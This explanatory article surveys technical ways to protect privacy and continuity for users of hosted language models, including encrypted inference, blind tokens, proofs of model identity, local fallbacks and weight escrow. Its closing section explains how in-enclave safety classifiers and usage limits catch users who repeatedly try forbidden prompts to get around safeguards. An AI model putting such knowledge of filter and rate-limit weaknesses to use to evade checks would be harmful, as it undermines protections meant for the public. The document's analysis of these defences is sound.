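Homomorphic encryption lets a server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, so it never decrypts the text and the user doesn't need to trust the chip. For example, a server could multiply an encrypted 3 by 4 and return an encrypted 12 without learning the 3 or the 12. A related method splits the data among several computers and depends on their operators not pooling what they hold.

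Both methods are still very slow for language models. The table combines figures from Zhou and colleagues on PUMA, a split-data system, with results from three 2026 papers: *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues); *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, which presents THEMIS; and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat), which presents AR-HE.

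| System | Model | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| PUMA (data split among three computers) | 7 billion parameters | About 5 minutes per token |
| Cachemir | Llama-3-8B | Less than 100 seconds per token |
| THEMIS | Llama-3-8B | About 6 minutes to process a 128-token input |
| AR-HE | GPT-2 small | 77 minutes for the prompt, then 9 minutes per token |

At 100 seconds per token, a 300-token letter would take more than eight hours to generate. If an ordinary server produces 100 tokens a second, it would finish the same letter in three seconds, about 10,000 times faster.

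AR-HE is slow even with a tiny model because it does more of the computation under encryption. Kanpak and Unat explain that existing systems need a round trip to the user's device for every token, whereas AR-HE also selects each token on the server. Their improvements cut the time per token from 4,715 seconds to 544, but the method is still far from practical for a tax adviser's letters. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) concluded that enclaves were the only practical way to protect language-model inference, and these newer results do not change that.

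### Requests that nobody can link to an account

A provider needs to know that a user is entitled to the service, but it does not need to know which user sent which request. Apple separates the two with blind signatures, which let a company sign a token without seeing it. A toy version uses a public number, 3, and a secret number, 7, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33:

1. The adviser's phone picks a token, 5, and a random disguise, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7 from her account.
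2. The provider checks the account and signs by raising 7 to the power of its secret number. This leaves 28.
3. The phone removes the disguise by dividing 28 by 2. The result, 14, is a valid signature on 5.
4. Later the phone sends 5 and 14 through a relay, without the account name. The provider can check the signature because 14³ leaves 5.

The provider saw 7 and 28 in the first exchange and 5 and 14 in the second. When there are many users and the numbers are hundreds of digits long, the provider cannot match the two exchanges.

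Blind tokens make it much harder for a provider to pick out one customer's requests, and so to give a critic worse answers or study her requests over months. The text of her requests may still identify her, and the provider can still close her account or refuse to issue it new tokens.

### Keeping the sensitive part at home

Customers can hide some information without the provider's cooperation. Before the adviser sends a client's letter to the hosted model, a small model on her computer could replace the client's name and address with invented ones. The hosted model would draft the reply, and the local model would put the real details back.

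Zhou and colleagues found five systems of this general kind, all of which could run without the provider's help. These systems hide names better than meaning, and language models can infer details such as income and location from ordinary text. Removing more detail improves privacy but makes the draft less useful.

A firm can also keep a whole step of the work on its own machines. Lin and colleagues expect early versions of their search system to use a closed frontier model to coordinate the work and models the team fully controls to do the searching. The closed model still receives any text the search passes on, but the team keeps its search tools if it loses access to the closed model.

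### Proving which model answered

A developer can publish a signed fingerprint of a model's weights, which lets anyone who downloads the file check that nobody has altered it. Customers of a hosted model never receive the file, so they need other evidence that those weights produced their answers. Statistical tests can detect some cases where a provider has substituted a different model, but they give only indirect evidence.

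Attestation can provide better evidence of what the provider is running, with little overhead, if the measurement covers the weights and system instructions as well as the server's software. The user's device could then refuse to connect to a version it has not approved. But the provider can still shut down the approved version, and the user must then accept the new model or go without one.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider commits to a set of weights, then proves mathematically that those weights produced the answer, without revealing them or relying on special hardware. Zhou and colleagues report that one such system, zkLLM, works on models with up to 13 billion parameters and takes up to 15 minutes per proof. Providers could reduce computation by proving only a random sample of answers, as long as they could not predict which answers customers would check.

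TOPLOC is a faster method that records a compact fingerprint of the model's intermediate calculations. Jack Min Ong and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and reported that it needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Their tests produced no false alarms and missed no substitutions. The checker has to repeat the calculation with the real weights, so for a closed model the checker would have to be an auditor the developer trusts with them.

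Bills are harder to verify because some providers charge for reasoning tokens that customers never see, often more than ten times as many as the answer contains. CoIn, another system in the review, detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time, but it cannot confirm that the advertised model wrote the hidden tokens. Zhou and colleagues also compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model answered or how many tokens it used.

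### Working after a cut-off

Routing software can send a request to a second provider when the first one refuses or fails. Services such as OpenRouter do this, but using one adds another company that can read the requests and close the account. A firm can avoid that by running the routing software itself. It also needs to keep its instructions, test cases and records of customers' preferences in ordinary files that it can give to a second provider.

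Routing between hosted models does not help when one order covers all of them, but a model on the firm's own machine would keep working. Lee and colleagues explain that the speed of such a model often depends on how quickly the computer can move the weights from memory to the processor:

maximum tokens per second ≈ memory speed ÷ size of the weights used for each token

A laptop with a memory bandwidth of 100 GB a second could run a 3.5 GB model at up to 29 tokens a second and write a 300-token letter in about ten seconds. A 60 GB model that uses all its weights for every token would take at least three minutes to write the same letter, if the laptop had enough memory to run it. The smaller model may be the better fallback for someone who has to answer clients all day.

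To test the fallback, the firm could run 50 of last month's tasks through the local model and have staff compare the results without knowing which model produced them. Installing two local programs may add less protection than it appears to. Lee and colleagues note that Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models, both rely on llama.cpp. A fault in llama.cpp could therefore affect both.

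People without a powerful computer can combine several weaker ones to run a large model. Petals, a system that Alexander Borzunov and colleagues introduced in 2022, splits an open model's layers among volunteers' computers, and each computer passes its results to the next. It ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, at about one token a second on consumer graphics cards, so a 300-token letter would take five minutes. The project later reported up to six tokens a second for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. No single company can shut down such a pool, but volunteers can leave, return wrong results or recover some of the text they process.

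Escrow could extend this protection to closed models. Under an escrow agreement, a neutral third party holds a copy of a product and releases it to customers if a stated event occurs. Businesses have long used such agreements for the source code of ordinary software. A developer could encrypt its model's weights and divide the key among five trustees, so that any three of them could unlock the weights together. One dishonest trustee could then neither release the weights nor block their release, and the remaining trustees could still release them if two were absent.

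The release conditions would be harder to design. Bankruptcy is easy to verify, but someone would have to judge whether a provider had cut off a customer unfairly. The US government could forbid American trustees from releasing the weights, and sending a copy to foreign trustees might need an export licence. Customers would also need the software that serves the model and enough machines to run the model.

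### What each method leaves with the provider

| Method | Revoke access | Monitor use | Change the model | Set the terms | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with attestation | No limit | Strong limit if the hardware is secure | Makes changes visible | No limit, but outsiders may be able to inspect the rules | Consumer products from Apple, Google and Meta |
| Encrypted inference | No limit | Strong limit | No limit | Ordinary text filters stop working | Research |
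| Relays and blind tokens | Limits blocking of chosen requests, not accounts | Hides who is asking | Makes it harder to target one user | No limit | The same consumer products |
| Hiding details locally | No limit | Partial limit | No limit | No limit | Mostly research |
| Proofs of model identity | No limit | No limit | Reveals substitution | No limit | Mostly research |
| Routing and portable records | Limits any one provider | No limit; a routing company may also see requests | User can leave | User can leave | Commercial services |
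| Local fallback | Removes it for local work | Removes it for local work | User decides | Only the licence remains | Widely available, usually with weaker models |
| Weights in escrow | Limits it if the release works | No limit before release | Preserves one version | Depends on the release licence | Common for ordinary software |
| Pooled open weights | No single company can do it | Other participants may see text | Participants decide | Only the licence remains | Volunteer projects |

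The methods that protect privacy do almost nothing to prevent access from being revoked. If Anthropic had run Fable 5 in a perfect enclave in June 2026, the Commerce Department's letter would have ended access just as quickly. Apple says it "retains complete control over PCC software" even in Google's data centres, so Apple can still change or end the service.

A provider can also withdraw privacy protection. Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram messages in the same week that it announced Incognito Chat, saying that few people used the encryption. Users who have a model's weights and the hardware to run them do not depend on such decisions. The nearest substitutes for running a model oneself are a computing pool that no single company controls, independent hosts of the same open weights in several countries, or an escrow agreement with machines ready to run the model.

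### Catching abuse without reading the chats

A provider that cannot read chats cannot review them for signs of an attack, so Meta runs the checks inside the enclave. Christakis and Swire explain that safety classifiers there scan both the prompt and the answer and can trigger a refusal, which goes back to the user in encrypted form. Meta's staff see neither the request nor the refusal. The system can also temporarily block someone who repeatedly tries to get around the safeguards.

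These checks have the usual weaknesses of automated filters, and nobody reviews their mistakes unless a user reports a conversation. Meta deletes each chat when it ends, so it cannot connect suspicious questions spread over several weeks. If the Tumbler Ridge shooter had used such a service, no reviewer could have read her chats and recommended calling the police. The privacy also makes the assistant less convenient, because it remembers nothing from earlier conversations.

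The design may also protect Meta in court. Many lawsuits over chatbots depend on what the provider knew, so a company that cannot read chats faces less legal risk than one whose careful monitoring creates evidence against it. Christakis and Swire therefore think accountability would have to move to the design stage, when the company decides what its filters should catch. Independent auditors could examine the filter rules, including checking for any that protect the company from criticism, and attestation could show that the approved version was running.

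Some designs keep more of the ability to detect patterns across conversations. The systems that OpenAI and Anthropic developed for business customers can compare conversations over time while the customer keeps the stored text. Blind tokens can also limit how much each person uses a service without revealing what they ask. At Google, a separate server checks the device and enforces usage limits before issuing anonymous tokens. If the limit were 50 requests a day, an attacker would need ten days to try 500 versions of a forbidden prompt on one account. The attacker could open more accounts, though, and the limit would also stop an honest adviser who needed to write 60 letters in one day.

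Christakis and Swire argue that the right level of protection depends on where people use the chatbot. An assistant inside WhatsApp, for example, should not weaken the privacy people expect for their messages.
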